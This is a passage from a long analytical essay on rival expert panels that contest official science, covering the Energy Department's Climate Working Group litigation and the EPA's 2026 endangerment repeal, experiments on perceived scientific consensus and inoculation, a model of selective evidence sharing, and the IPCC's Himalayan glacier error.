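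William Young, a federal judge in Massachusetts, rejected the exemption two weeks later. The group's report ended by recommending a different approach to climate policy, and Young (2025) wrote that to call this a mere review of the literature "borders on sophistry". But he refused to order the immediate release of the group's records, reasoning that waiting would not do the plaintiffs irreparable harm because they could still challenge any final rule that relied on the report.

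In December the government stopped contesting the claim against the department. On 30 January 2026 Young declared that the department had broken the law. Maize (2026) quotes Young's list of violations in *DOE’s climate warming FACA fiasco*. The list covers the creation and use of the committee, open meetings, open records, and "fair balance and influence". Young treated these as established because the government had not denied them. The ruling is clear on the law, but the public might have learned more from a trial about how Wright chose the members.

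The plaintiffs had also asked Young to make the department take the report off its website and to bar it from giving the group more work, but he did neither. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he concluded that the release of records had remedied the harm. He also dismissed the EPA from the case because he found no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had violated the act. The Environmental Defense Fund's press release, *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026), doesn't mention the EPA's dismissal. In it, the president of the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that the report was still on government websites.

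The request to bar further work had a practical purpose. In December 2025 Politico reported that, according to Curry, the government had asked the same team to write the next National Climate Assessment, the official report on how climate change affects the United States. The administration had already removed the previous edition, published in 2023, from government websites.

### Inside the working group

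By March 2026 the two advocacy groups had put more than 100,000 pages of the panel's records online, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Records of the Trump administration’s Climate Working Group* (2026). The records show that the report was meant for the EPA from an early stage. On 14 April 2025 an Energy Department official sent the authors passages from the Clean Air Act to help with "targeting your work". Five days later an official told them that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the endangerment finding, and that the EPA wanted the document to be "DOE-branded". On 24 April they learned that the EPA would wait for their work and include it in its rule.

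Agencies often commission technical documents to support a rule, and the EPA had prepared one for the 2009 finding. But Wright told the public he had commissioned the report to encourage a more thoughtful conversation, and did not mention that it was meant to support a rule the EPA was already writing.

*Internal DOE Documents Confirm Climate Report Was Created to Justify Administration Policy* (Duffy, 2026) quotes an email in which one report author hoped the report would provide enough "reasonable scientific doubt" to call the EPA's original reasoning into question. The phrase recalls the Tobacco Institute's 1972 memo about "creating doubt", but nothing in the email suggests that its author privately believed the opposite, as the cigarette companies did. Doubt was also a weak legal argument, because the Clean Air Act covers pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the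 public, which lets the EPA act before the evidence is conclusive.

Duffy, a climate scientist who worked in President Biden's White House, was writing for the website of one of the plaintiffs. His account of the internal review is still damaging because it relies on the department's own records. All the reviewers worked for the department, and they had about two days, one of them a Sunday, to read a 149-page technical report. The official who managed the review told the authors that most comments would probably be rejected, and called the process "partly a CYA exercise", meaning it was partly intended to protect the department from blame.

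The reviewers still took the task seriously. They called passages misleading in 29 places, and the authors left 20 of those passages unchanged. The authors may have been right to leave some of them, but nobody outside the group checked how they handled the comments, whereas the IPCC has review editors who do this. Curry said that several of the reviews were very useful and that the group had made "fairly minor changes" in response. On 3 August Koonin suggested to his colleagues that they might publish the version the reviewers had seen, but wondered whether this would reveal "too much of how the sausage was made".

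The authors said that officials did not edit their text, and none of this contradicts them. Wright had little need to edit it, because they already agreed with him on the question he had assigned them.

The department later called the report a draft and said the public comments had served as its peer review, according to Chemnick (2025), in *DOE climate report could create problems for EPA*. But the EPA had "reviewed and relied upon" a version dated 27 May, two months before the public could comment. In 2009 the EPA had rejected Heartland's rival report partly because it found no evidence of an open review.

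### How the EPA dropped the report

The EPA's July 2025 proposal argued mainly that the Clean Air Act gives the agency no power to regulate greenhouse gases for their effect on the climate. As an alternative, it argued that the science did not support the 2009 finding, and this argument came almost entirely from the working group. Chemnick counted 28 references to the group's report, while the Environmental Defense Fund counted 22.

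By the autumn, lawyers on both sides expected the EPA to abandon the scientific argument. Jody Freeman of Harvard Law School said that keeping it would invite a court to find that the agency had ignored overwhelming evidence. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the agency's air office under President George W. Bush and now represents industry, said the EPA could not have responded meaningfully to all the comments on the science in the time it had (Chemnick, 2025, *Why EPA might purge climate skepticism from its endangerment repeal*). The agency had received more than half a million comments on the proposal as a whole.

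The legal argument was also more useful to the administration. If a court accepted the EPA's new view of the science, a later president's EPA could reverse that view and be entitled to the same deference. But only Congress could restore the power to regulate if the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act does not cover climate change.

The EPA completed the repeal on 12 February 2026 and published it six days later. In a footnote to its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency cited "concerns raised by some commenters" and wrote that it was not relying on the May draft or the July report "for any aspect of this final action". It made no new finding about climate science but said that its administrator, Lee Zeldin, still had concerns about the 2009 analysis. According to *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026), the agency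 answered the National Academies by saying that the repeal was a matter of statutory interpretation.

The agency now reads "air pollution" in the act's vehicle section as pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, which excludes gases that cause harm by warming the whole planet. It also argues that it may not issue an endangerment finding without setting emission standards at the same time, and that it must link the danger to the particular vehicles it regulates. Finally, it argues that Congress would have had to clearly authorise such a far-reaching policy.

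The EPA also argued that vehicle standards were futile. It estimated that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would reduce global warming by about 0.013°C by 2050 and 0.037°C by 2100, which is less than the normal variation in measured temperatures. But a small permanent change can matter even if it is hard to detect from one year to the next. In 2009 the agency had answered this kind of argument by saying that climate change has many contributors, each fairly small, and that all of them have to do their part.

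The futility argument resembles the working group's claim that American policies have effects too small to detect, and the July draft included a case study of vehicle emissions. The agency instead credited modelling that commenters had submitted and it had checked. For this purpose, it assumed that the climate models were valid, although the working group had written that the detailed models "offer little guidance".

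The panel's report therefore failed as evidence, but the policy it supported went ahead. The report may have helped the administration present the repeal to the public in July 2025, but it probably did little to cause the repeal. The EPA already had its legal argument, and in the spring of 2025 the author who hoped for reasonable doubt had heard that the lawyers "believe they can win this fight without the science".

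### The lawsuits over the repeal

Environmental and public health groups challenged the repeal of the endangerment finding in court on 18 February 2026, the day the EPA published it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The repeal also removed the greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks, and was due to take effect on 20 April. The federal appeals court in Washington has to hear such cases first, but another law firm, Davis Polk (2026), expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court.

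Much depends on how the judges read *Massachusetts v. EPA*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2007 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. Opponents of the repeal argue that the ruling settles that the agency has authority to regulate these gases. The EPA replies that the court only overturned its refusal to regulate and did not require it to start a climate programme.

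The courts may uphold the repeal without considering whether greenhouse gases are dangerous if they accept any one of the EPA's arguments. If they reject them all, the agency cannot rely on the working group's report, because it has disclaimed the report. To repeal the finding on scientific grounds, the EPA would have to publish a new proposal, invite comments again and explain why it disagrees with the National Academies.

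## How rival experts change opinion: experiments and a model

The EPA completed its repeal without relying on the Climate Working Group, so that panel may have persuaded few decision-makers. In the older cases, the effect of a rival panel is hard to separate from that of its sponsors' other campaigning. Psychologists can isolate the effect by showing a claim of expert disagreement to a random group of people and comparing their answers with those of people who didn't see it. In most American experiments, signs of disagreement lower people's estimates of how much scientists agree. They have much smaller effects on people's own beliefs and policy preferences.

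### A little dissent

Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, gave 1,000 Americans different accounts of how far scientists agreed about an environmental problem. Even a small sceptical minority reduced support for dealing with it. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) describes one comparison from the experiment, in which support was significantly lower at 80 per cent agreement than at 98 per cent. If this is right, a sponsor can reduce public support just by keeping a few dissenters in view, without winning the scientific argument.

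Support was highest among people who learned nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen inferred that the public assumes almost complete agreement until someone suggests otherwise. Later surveys make this doubtful for climate change, because Americans who had seen no message put agreement among climate scientists at only 55 to 73 per cent on average. Perhaps people don't think about disagreement until they read about the debate, and even a report of near-unanimity reminds them that some scientists dissent.

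In *“Counting votes” in public responses to scientific disputes*, 2,600 Americans read a mock article about a dispute on one of eight topics, such as dietary salt or dark matter. The researchers varied the split of experts between the two camps in 13 steps, from 100–0 to 0–100. The split affected how much agreement readers perceived among the experts, but had less effect on readers' attitudes to the topic.

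### Quoting both sides

One response to a rival panel is to publish how many experts are on each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether an exact count is enough. In his first three experiments, participants saw how many critics had given each of ten films a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated the film's overall score on a review website. Some also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews, labelled as such. These readers distinguished less sharply between films that critics agreed were good and films that divided them. The difference between the two groups was fairly small in the first two experiments, at 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations. It rose to 0.59 in the third, where participants had to rate each excerpt and so could not skip it.

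A fourth experiment, with 393 participants, used the opinions of a panel of leading American economists. Of the economists, 93 per cent agreed and 2 per cent disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. On a statement about the minimum wage, 38 per cent agreed and 36 per cent disagreed. Each participant saw the percentages for one statement, and some also read a comment from an economist on each side. The comments made little difference where the economists were divided, but where nearly all of them agreed, participants who read the comments perceived less agreement and were less likely to think there was enough of it to guide government policy.

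These effects were modest, accounting for 2 or 3 per cent of the variation in answers that other factors did not explain. They are still striking because readers could see the exact figures and knew that each side had supplied one of the comments. Northwestern University reports a more hopeful result from research on climate coverage, in which a statement emphasising the expert consensus reduced the weight readers gave to climate change deniers. The two results are compatible if such statements reduce the distortion without removing it.

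Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, ran a similar test with 714 Americans on climate change, which people tend to feel more strongly about than anonymous films or carbon taxes. Those who read a mock news article that presented contrarian scientists alongside mainstream ones estimated scientific agreement at 63.5 per cent on average, compared with 68.9 per cent in the control group. The article had no significant effect on readers' own acceptance of climate change or their support for climate policy.

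### The Oregon petition

A petition offers thousands of names and hardly any text, whereas a rival expert panel offers a few names and a long report. The best-known petition against climate science is the Global Warming Petition Project, run by the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine. More than 31,000 Americans with science degrees, about 9,000 of them with doctorates, have signed its statement that there is no scientific evidence that carbon dioxide from human activity will, in the foreseeable future, "cause catastrophic heating of the Earth's atmosphere".

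Anyone with a bachelor's degree in science could sign the petition, and Cook and colleagues put the share of signatories without expertise in climate science at over 99 per cent. The names are hard to check because the list gives no affiliations. Critics also point out that 31,000 is only about 0.3 per cent of the 10.6 million people who have graduated in science in the United States since 1970, though this comparison is a little unfair because nobody asked all of them to sign. The wording is a more serious problem, because a scientist who accepts that humans are warming the planet could sign in good faith if they doubted that the result would be catastrophic. Even 31,000 climatologists would therefore not have refuted the usual figure of 97 per cent agreement, which concerns only whether humans are causing the warming.

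Fred Singer's Science and Environmental Policy Project had earlier co-sponsored a conference that produced a similar list, the Leipzig Declaration of 1995. The declaration had 105 signatories, 12 of whom denied having signed.

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, measured how the Oregon petition affects opinion. They first asked 1,000 Americans about six common arguments against climate science, and found that the claim that there is no scientific consensus was the most familiar and the most convincing. For the main experiment they recruited 2,167 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, read one or more messages, and estimated again. The petition appeared without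 its source.

| What participants saw | Average change in estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A word puzzle (control group) | +0.4 |
| A pie chart showing 97% agreement | +19.7 |
| The petition | −9.0 |
| The pie chart, then the petition | −0.5 |
| The pie chart and a general warning, then the petition | +6.5 |
| The pie chart, a general warning and a detailed one, then the petition | +12.7 |

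The petition cancelled the whole benefit of the pie chart. Part of that benefit probably came from participants repeating the "97%" they had just read when asked for a percentage. The petition contains no percentage to repeat, so the nine-point fall in their estimates is better evidence that they changed their minds, though only about what scientists think. The messages had no notable effect on whether participants themselves believed in climate change or worried about it. The one exception was a small rise in support for public action among those who saw only the pie chart.

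Van der Linden and his colleagues nevertheless think that perceived agreement matters as a "gateway" to changes in other beliefs. Logemann and colleagues, who include van der Linden, reanalysed two experiments with the petition to test whether lowering perceived agreement also changes other beliefs. In the larger experiment, with 755 Americans, the petition lowered the average estimate of scientific agreement from 72 to 63 per cent. It also reduced support for public action, but exposure explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in support, compared with 6 per cent of the variation in the estimates. In the smaller experiment, with 207 participants, the effect on support was not statistically significant.

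These results are consistent with the gateway theory but do not establish it, because the researchers measured all the beliefs together and cannot tell whether people revised their view of the scientists before revising their own beliefs. Van der Linden also told Dolan (2025, *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model*) that the samples did not represent the whole population and that he and his colleagues had tested only one kind of misinformation.

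### Warning people beforehand

In psychology, inoculation means warning people about a misleading argument and refuting it before they meet it. Van der Linden and colleagues tested two warnings. The general one was that some politically motivated groups try to make scientists look divided. The detailed one added facts about the petition, including that some signatures were fraudulent, such as those of Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls. The general warning preserved about a third of the pie chart's effect, and the two together preserved about two-thirds.

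These warnings worked for Republicans as well as Democrats, even though the subject is divisive. However, only 390 participants identified as Republicans, about 65 in each of the six groups, so the party figures are rough. A warning about a particular petition also requires knowing about it in advance, and officials who expect a rival report seldom know exactly what will be in it.

Cook and colleagues tried warning people about the tactic instead. In an experiment with 392 Americans, they explained how sponsors use "fake experts", people who seem qualified but have no relevant expertise. Their example was an old cigarette advertisement claiming that 20,679 physicians found Lucky Strikes "less irritating". They mentioned that similar methods appear in the climate debate but did not name the Oregon petition, which some participants then read.

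People who read the petition without a warning put scientific agreement at 44.5 per cent on average, compared with 51.6 per cent for those who were warned and 54.5 per cent for the control group. Neither the petition's average effect nor the warning's was statistically significant. The significant result was that the petition mainly influenced people who strongly supported free markets, and that the warning removed this influence. This makes some sense, because someone who dislikes regulation may also dislike being manipulated by an industry.

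*The effect of misinformation and inoculation* (Schmid-Petri and Bürger, 2021) repeated the experiment with 629 people in Germany and found that neither the petition nor the warning had much effect. This result is hard to interpret because nearly two-thirds of the participants had university degrees and average acceptance of climate change was 4.24 on a five-point scale. The study also can't show whether the warning works against a persuasive petition, since this one persuaded hardly anyone.

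Other tests of inoculation have had mixed results. Maertens, Anseel and van der Linden, in *Combatting climate change misinformation*, found that inoculation still protected people who saw the misleading message a week later. Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024) found that people warned about dubious experts on climate change and genetically modified food clicked on fewer unreliable headlines. But Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, tested six strategies on 6,816 people and found almost no evidence that any of them worked. Warnings can help, but an agency would be unwise to depend on them.

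### What survey experiments leave out

In these experiments people read one or two short messages and usually answer questions a few minutes later, whereas tobacco companies repeated their message for decades. The experiments may therefore understate the effect of such a campaign, particularly since the control groups had already lived through years of similar claims. The experiments may also overstate the effect, because participants have to read material they would skip at home. Cook and colleagues excluded 341 of the 1,092 recruits in their test of the news article for failing attention checks, so the results come from unusually attentive readers.

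The researchers also tested brief claims that experts disagree, not thousand-page counter-assessments. A long report might be more convincing because of its length, or have no effect on the public because nobody reads it. Van der Linden and his colleagues removed the petition's source, so people could not discount it as they might a report with Heartland's name on the cover.

Above all, the participants were ordinary members of the public, whereas a regulator has staff who can look up the studies behind a claim, and a judge hears from both sides. Regulators and judges may respond less to the appearance of disagreement and more to the evidence that reaches them.

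### A sponsor that falsifies nothing

People who weigh evidence carefully can still reach wrong conclusions if someone else selects it. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) shows this with a computer model of scientists, policy makers and a propagandist, who represents the sponsor.

The scientists compare two options. Everyone knows that option A works half the time. Option B works slightly more often, but nobody knows whether its success rate is slightly above or slightly below half. In each round, the scientists who favour B try it a fixed number of times and share the results with colleagues. The policy makers start out doubting B, run no trials, and hear from some or all of the scientists. The propagandist sees every result but passes on to the policy makers only those in which B succeeded less than half the time. Scientists and policy makers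 both update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Every result in the model is genuine, and the propagandist has no influence over the scientists. In many of the simulations, the scientists still became almost certain that B was better while the policy makers became almost certain that it was worse. Weatherall and colleagues compare the process to a tug of war, in which the scientists' results on average pull the policy makers towards the truth and the propagandist's selection of results pulls them away.

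### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose a treatment works 55 per cent of the time. An official considers only two possible rates, 55 and 45 per cent, and starts out thinking them equally likely. Researchers carry out twenty studies with ten trials each.

Some studies will be misleading by chance. The probability that a ten-trial study has fewer than five successes is the sum, for i from 0 to 4, of

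C(10, i) × 0.55^i × 0.45^(10 − i) ≈ 0.26,

where C(10, i) is the number of ways to arrange i successes among ten trials. So about 26 per cent of such studies show fewer than half successes. With 100 trials in a study the figure is about 13 per cent, and with 1,000 it is under 0.1 per cent.

Under Bayes' rule, each success multiplies the odds in favour of the true rate by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each failure multiplies them by 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. A success and a failure cancel out, so only the difference between the number of successes and the number of failures affects the odds.

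An average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, a surplus of one success. Twenty average studies therefore have a surplus of 20, and the odds in favour of the truth become (0.55/0.45)^20, or about 55 to 1. This is a probability of 55/56, or 98 per cent.

About 5.23 of the twenty studies will be misleading. These average roughly 3.49 successes and 6.51 failures, a surplus of 3.03 failures each, or about 15.8 in total. If a sponsor repeats these studies and the official treats the repeats as new evidence, the surplus of successes falls from 20 to about 4.2. If the official hears only the misleading studies, failures outnumber successes by about 15.8.

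| What the official hears | Surplus | Odds for the true rate | Belief in the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty studies, once each | 20 successes | 55 to 1 | 98% |
| All twenty, with the misleading ones repeated as if new | 4.2 successes | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| Only the misleading studies | 15.8 failures | 1 to 24 | 4% |

The official who hears everything, including repeats, still moves in the right direction, but so slowly that reaching 98 per cent would take about 96 studies instead of 20. That delay could satisfy a sponsor that only wants to postpone a decision.

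### Which assumptions matter

The 70 per cent figure assumes that the official counts the same study twice. An official who recognised the repeats would stay at 98 per cent. When Weatherall and colleagues reran their model without double counting, the propagandist was weaker but could still mislead policy makers, because most policy makers hear from only some of the scientists. Suppose the official in the example reads four average studies, and the sponsor supplies the misleading ones from the other sixteen. The official's belief in the truth falls to about 15 per cent, even though no study is counted twice.

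The official also does not consider how the results were selected. Someone who knew that there had been twenty studies, and that the sponsor forwarded every unfavourable one, could learn a lot from receiving only five. If the treatment worked 45 per cent of the time, about ten of the twenty should have been unfavourable. An official who knew this would be about 94 per cent confident of the truth from the number received alone. A sponsor therefore benefits from not disclosing the total number of studies. Readers of Heartland's 2013 volume, for example, could not tell how many articles its editors had left out.

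Small studies and small effects give the sponsor more misleading results to share. If researchers put the same 200 trials into two studies of 100, the sponsor would have no misleading study to share about three times out of four. If the treatment worked 70 per cent of the time, only about 5 per cent of ten-trial studies would show success in fewer than half their trials. The result also depends on the official's initial belief. The model's policy makers start with an average belief of 25 per cent. If the official started there, they would reach 95 per cent after hearing every study once, but only 43 per cent if the misleading ones were repeated.

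More research does not necessarily help, because if officials listen to a fixed number of scientists, a larger field mainly gives the sponsor a wider choice of misleading results. A long debate can also give the sponsor more time to share those results. Weatherall and colleagues recommend funding a few large studies rather than many small ones, or having scientists combine small studies before publishing. Combining studies works because it counts every study once. Reviewers did this with the many small studies of second-hand smoke.

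A sponsor can also pay for its own studies and publish only the ones it likes. In the model, it does best by making each study as small as possible. For the treatment in the example, it could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and report only the 450 or so failures. But this costs more than sharing other people's results and is easier to criticise, because readers may reject results based on who paid for them.

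Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. Weatherall and his colleagues replaced the propagandist with a reporter who presents one result for each side in every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than if the reporter had picked two results at random. In the example, a balanced pair of studies moves the odds about a quarter as far as a random pair. This adds to the effect Koehler found, in which readers underestimate agreement even when they know the count.

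Weatherall and his colleagues think their model and the historical record give strong reason to believe that the tobacco industry's strategy helped to delay regulation. The model does show that selective sharing could have had this effect without any fraud. It cannot show how large the effect was, because they chose the success rates and study sizes instead of measuring them. The model also fits the dispute over second-hand smoke better than the dispute over smoking itself. The effect of second-hand smoke is small enough to give a sponsor plenty of genuine negative results to share, but the effect of smoking is so large that chance alone would produce few studies that failed to find it. To maintain doubt about smoking, the companies relied more on genuine research into other causes of cancer, which the model does not represent.

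## Why some rival panels delayed action and others did not

Selective sharing can mislead policy makers in a computer model. The six real cases had much more varied results.

| Case | Sponsor | Disclosure | Who chose the authors | Target | Effect on the official conclusion | Effect on policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco research council | Cigarette companies | Sponsors named; lawyers' role in special projects hidden | Scientists ranked the grants; lawyers approved special projects | Evidence that smoking causes disease | None apparent | Congress required warnings in 1965; further delay likely, length unknown |
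| Second-hand smoke reviews | Cigarette companies | Varied from open to concealed | Companies, their lawyers and consultants | Surgeon General's and EPA assessments | EPA improved its report but kept its conclusion | No national workplace rule; many states and towns acted |
| Global Climate Coalition | Utilities, coal, oil and car companies | Open lobby | Members' staff and paid consultants | IPCC report of 1995 | None | United States never ratified Kyoto |
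| Heartland's panel (NIPCC) | Heartland and two allied groups | Publisher named, main donors anonymous | The panel's leaders | IPCC reports | None | None found |
| Glyphosate panels | Monsanto | Funding declared, editing concealed | A consultancy Monsanto hired | IARC's cancer classification | None | Little; most regulators already agreed |
| Climate Working Group | US Energy Department | Sponsor named, link to the EPA's rule not mentioned | The energy secretary | EPA finding of 2009 | National Academies reaffirmed it | EPA repealed the finding on legal grounds |

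No sponsor persuaded the official assessors to reverse their scientific conclusion. The effects on policy differ much more.

### Hidden sponsors

Hiding who paid for a panel did not consistently make it more effective. Some of the tobacco evidence fits the idea that secrecy helped, since the organisers of the McGill symposium did not mention the industry in their invitation letter and few people knew about the lawyers' special projects. But the tobacco companies advertised their research council widely, and it lasted 44 years. The Global Climate Coalition was openly a lobby and got the result it wanted in the Senate. Heartland hid its main donors and still failed to persuade the EPA.

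*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) argues that disclosing a conflict of interest does not reduce the bias it causes and may even increase it, which helps explain why openness made so little difference. Peer review does not solve the problem either, because a study can be technically sound and still distract from the harm of smoking.

Most of what is known about hidden sponsors comes from lawsuits and leaks. Sponsors that were never exposed are missing from the table, so these cases may understate how well concealment works.

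### Audiences that can check the evidence

The coalition failed to persuade the delegates in Geneva, many of whom knew the IPCC's work, but did much better with American senators. In July 1995, after governments agreed in Berlin to negotiate emission limits, its public relations firm had drawn up a new strategy, which Brulle describes as a campaign aimed at key members of Congress. Local business leaders would make the coalition's case in particular districts, and a recruited economist would make it in the media. Heartland's panel also did better on television than with the EPA's scientists.

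Lay audiences are not always easy to persuade, though. Jurors in California found against Monsanto, and lawyers expected judges to reject the Climate Working Group's science. In a trial, each side can demand documents and question the other's experts. Senators debating the Kyoto negotiations had no such procedure, so the coalition's own critique of the sceptics stayed hidden. The opponents' ability to check a claim seems to matter more than the audience's scientific training.

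Even this does not explain the glyphosate case. Regulators had the staff to check Monsanto's claims, and most regulators agreed with the company before its panels reported.

### Written replies

A duty to reply in writing makes weak criticisms easier to identify. After the EPA issued its 2009 endangerment finding, several groups asked it to reconsider because of mistakes in the IPCC's 2007 report. The coal company Peabody Energy and the State of Texas pointed to a statement that 55 per cent of the Netherlands is below sea level. The correct figure is 26 per cent, and another 29 per cent is at risk of river flooding. In its reply, the EPA agreed that the statement was wrong, traced it to a Dutch government agency, and noted that it had not used the statement in the finding or the supporting documents. Anyone still citing the mistake against the finding then had to explain why it mattered to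 Americans' health.

In 2025 the same duty gave the EPA a reason to drop the Climate Working Group's report and rely on legal arguments. *Trump EPA Dropped Controversial DOE Report From Endangerment Finding Repeal* (Pillion, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that, under its reading of the law, it "cannot resolve remaining scientific controversies in this regulatory context".

Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) object in *Eliminating the Foundation* that the repeal still depends on the scientific conclusion that emissions from new vehicles are too small to matter. In April 2026, 24 state attorneys general and a group of environmental and health organisations asked the EPA to reconsider. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, they complained that the agency had relied on technical analyses it carried out after public comment closed.

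Written replies can protect a scientific conclusion, but preparing them takes time and can delay action, which may be all the sponsor wants. The tobacco industry's many comments probably delayed the EPA's report on second-hand smoke, and the workplace safety agency, OSHA, held long hearings on a rule it later withdrew.

### Bodies that can block action

Sponsors can delay action more easily when a decision needs another body's consent. Just 34 of the 100 senators could block the Kyoto Protocol. OSHA could drop its plan for a national workplace rule on its own, but it could not stop California or private employers from restricting smoking.

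Legislators who have the power to block action also need a reason to use it. In October 1992 the Senate approved the original UN climate treaty by voice vote, and the coalition supported the treaty because it contained no binding limits. Senators became hostile once the negotiations threatened to impose costs on the United States but not on China. Congress could also have blocked cigarette warnings in 1965, but it chose to require them.

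By contrast, the administration that sponsored the Climate Working Group wanted to change the existing policy. Opponents could ask judges to block the repeal, so the administration needed arguments that would survive in court, not just a report that might give a senator an excuse to vote no.

Unlike any company, the administration could dismiss the scientists working on the official assessment. In the same spring that Wright chose his five authors, the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026).

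The power to block explains more of the pattern than the other factors, especially when the audience does not have to give reasons. Rival panels seem most useful to sponsors who want to keep things as they are. Six cases are too few to establish this as a rule, particularly since these six left unusually good records.

### Separating the panels from the lobbying

Even where action stalled, the rival experts may not have been the cause. The coalition and its allies were also lobbying and advertising throughout the Kyoto negotiations. Cost estimates may also have mattered more than doubts about climate science. Franta's *Weaponizing economics* traces a group of economic consultants whom the petroleum industry hired from the 1990s to the 2010s. They used models that inflated the cost of climate policies and ignored the benefits, and the public often heard their results described as independent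 work. If these studies caused delay, rival experts were still partly responsible, but they were economists rather than climate scientists.

The most precise estimate of industry's influence on a climate law measures the effect of lobbying on the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions. The House passed the bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode compared companies' share prices with the prices of bets, traded at the time, on whether the bill would become law. If a company's shares fell when the bill's chances rose, investors presumably expected the bill to hurt it. emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* explains that Meng and Rode combined these results with lobbying records and found that companies expecting to lose lobbied more effectively than those expecting to gain. Using a game-theoretic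 model, they calculated that lobbying as a whole had lowered the bill's chances by 13 percentage points, at an expected cost to society of $60 billion.

This estimate depends on the model and does not include a separate figure for rival panels, but it shows that even a small effect could matter. At the same rate, a panel that lowered the bill's chances by a tenth of a percentage point would have caused about $460 million in expected damage, more than a thousand times what Heartland budgeted for its panel in a year. Historians could not detect such a small change in the odds.

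Other attempts to measure the effect of industry-funded doubt are less direct. The Narwhal's *Research confirms ExxonMobil, Koch-funded climate denial echo chamber polluted mainstream media* reports on a study by Justin Farrell of Yale, who analysed 20 years of data on organisations that disputed climate science. The article presents the study as proof that ExxonMobil and the Koch family foundations were the key funders of the spread of misinformation. But donors may choose groups that already agree with them, and a claim can appear in newspapers for years without changing any votes.

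The question also matters in lawsuits, because oil companies' lawyers argue that plaintiffs cannot prove that any deception contributed substantially to the damage. The New Republic's *The Road Not Taken* suggests comparing what scientists think with what the public believes they think. More than 99 per cent of the scientific literature agrees that humans are causing climate change, but a 2015 poll found that only one American in ten knew how strong the agreement was. This gap is weak evidence of the industry's influence, because many people are also badly informed about scientific subjects that no industry disputes.

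Comparing countries is more promising. In Britain, the Royal College of Physicians published its report on smoking in 1962, two years before the Surgeon General's. Gilmore and her colleagues describe how British governments then relied on voluntary agreements and took advice from a committee that included industry-nominated scientists. Under the first agreement, in 1972, cigarette packets could carry advice such as "leave a long stub". Health warnings became compulsory only in 1991, after a European directive that the British government had opposed. The United States had legislated for them in 1965, despite the tobacco council. The comparison is imperfect because British manufacturers also paid for research, but it suggests that an industry with a place inside the official process has less need of a rival panel.

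Stronger evidence would have to come from the people who made the decisions. Successive drafts of a rule could show whether officials changed their minds after reading a counter-assessment. Researchers could also compare similar states that faced the same lobbying but where only some legislatures received a counter-assessment, or send one to the staff of randomly selected legislators and track what those legislators did. The Climate Working Group comes closest to providing this kind of evidence because its internal emails are public, and they suggest that the EPA's lawyers thought they could win without the group.

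### The IPCC's glacier mistake

Official assessors need critics, because they make mistakes that their own procedures should have caught. In its 2007 report on the effects of climate change, the IPCC wrote that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. In the next sentence, it contradicted this by predicting that the glaciers would shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. Its source for the claim that they would disappear was a report by the campaign group WWF.

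Reviewers had noticed the problem. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review by an organisation of national science academies, reconstructs what happened from the comments on the drafts. David Saltz, an Israeli scientist, pointed out the contradiction, but the authors missed his comment. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University referred them to research suggesting that some glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing, and they replied that they had been unable to get the papers. The review editors did not correct the failure.

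The Indian government questioned a "very drastic conclusion" in the draft Summary for Policymakers and asked for a supporting reference. The authors then shortened that part. RealClimate notes that the 2035 claim appeared in neither the final summary nor the synthesis report. Government review, the stage that critics most distrust, may therefore have helped keep it out.

The mistake did not undermine the evidence that glaciers were shrinking. The Dutch environmental assessment agency checked the report's eight regional chapters and found no significant errors in their summary conclusions. The agency had itself supplied the report's wrong figure for land below sea level. Critics were still right that the IPCC had published an alarming prediction without adequate evidence and was slow to respond when challenged.

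In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chairman asked the InterAcademy Council to review the Panel's procedures. The council appointed twelve experts and took evidence from more than 400 people, including Ben Santer, whom the coalition had attacked in 1996, and John Christy, who later joined the Climate Working Group. Christy complained that lead authors did not always cite views they disagreed with. The council accepted that this was a risk and recommended that authors document the range of views they had considered.

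The council judged the IPCC's process successful overall but found serious faults. Some authors had expressed high confidence in statements with little evidence, or had made statements too vague to refute. It also said the review was not truly independent, because the people responsible for preparing each report chose its review editors.

Drafts of the 2007 report had attracted 90,000 comments, and some people warned the council that campaigners could overwhelm the authors. The council recommended that review editors identify the most important criticisms and that authors answer those in detail. This would also make it harder for a sponsor to delay an assessment by flooding it with objections.

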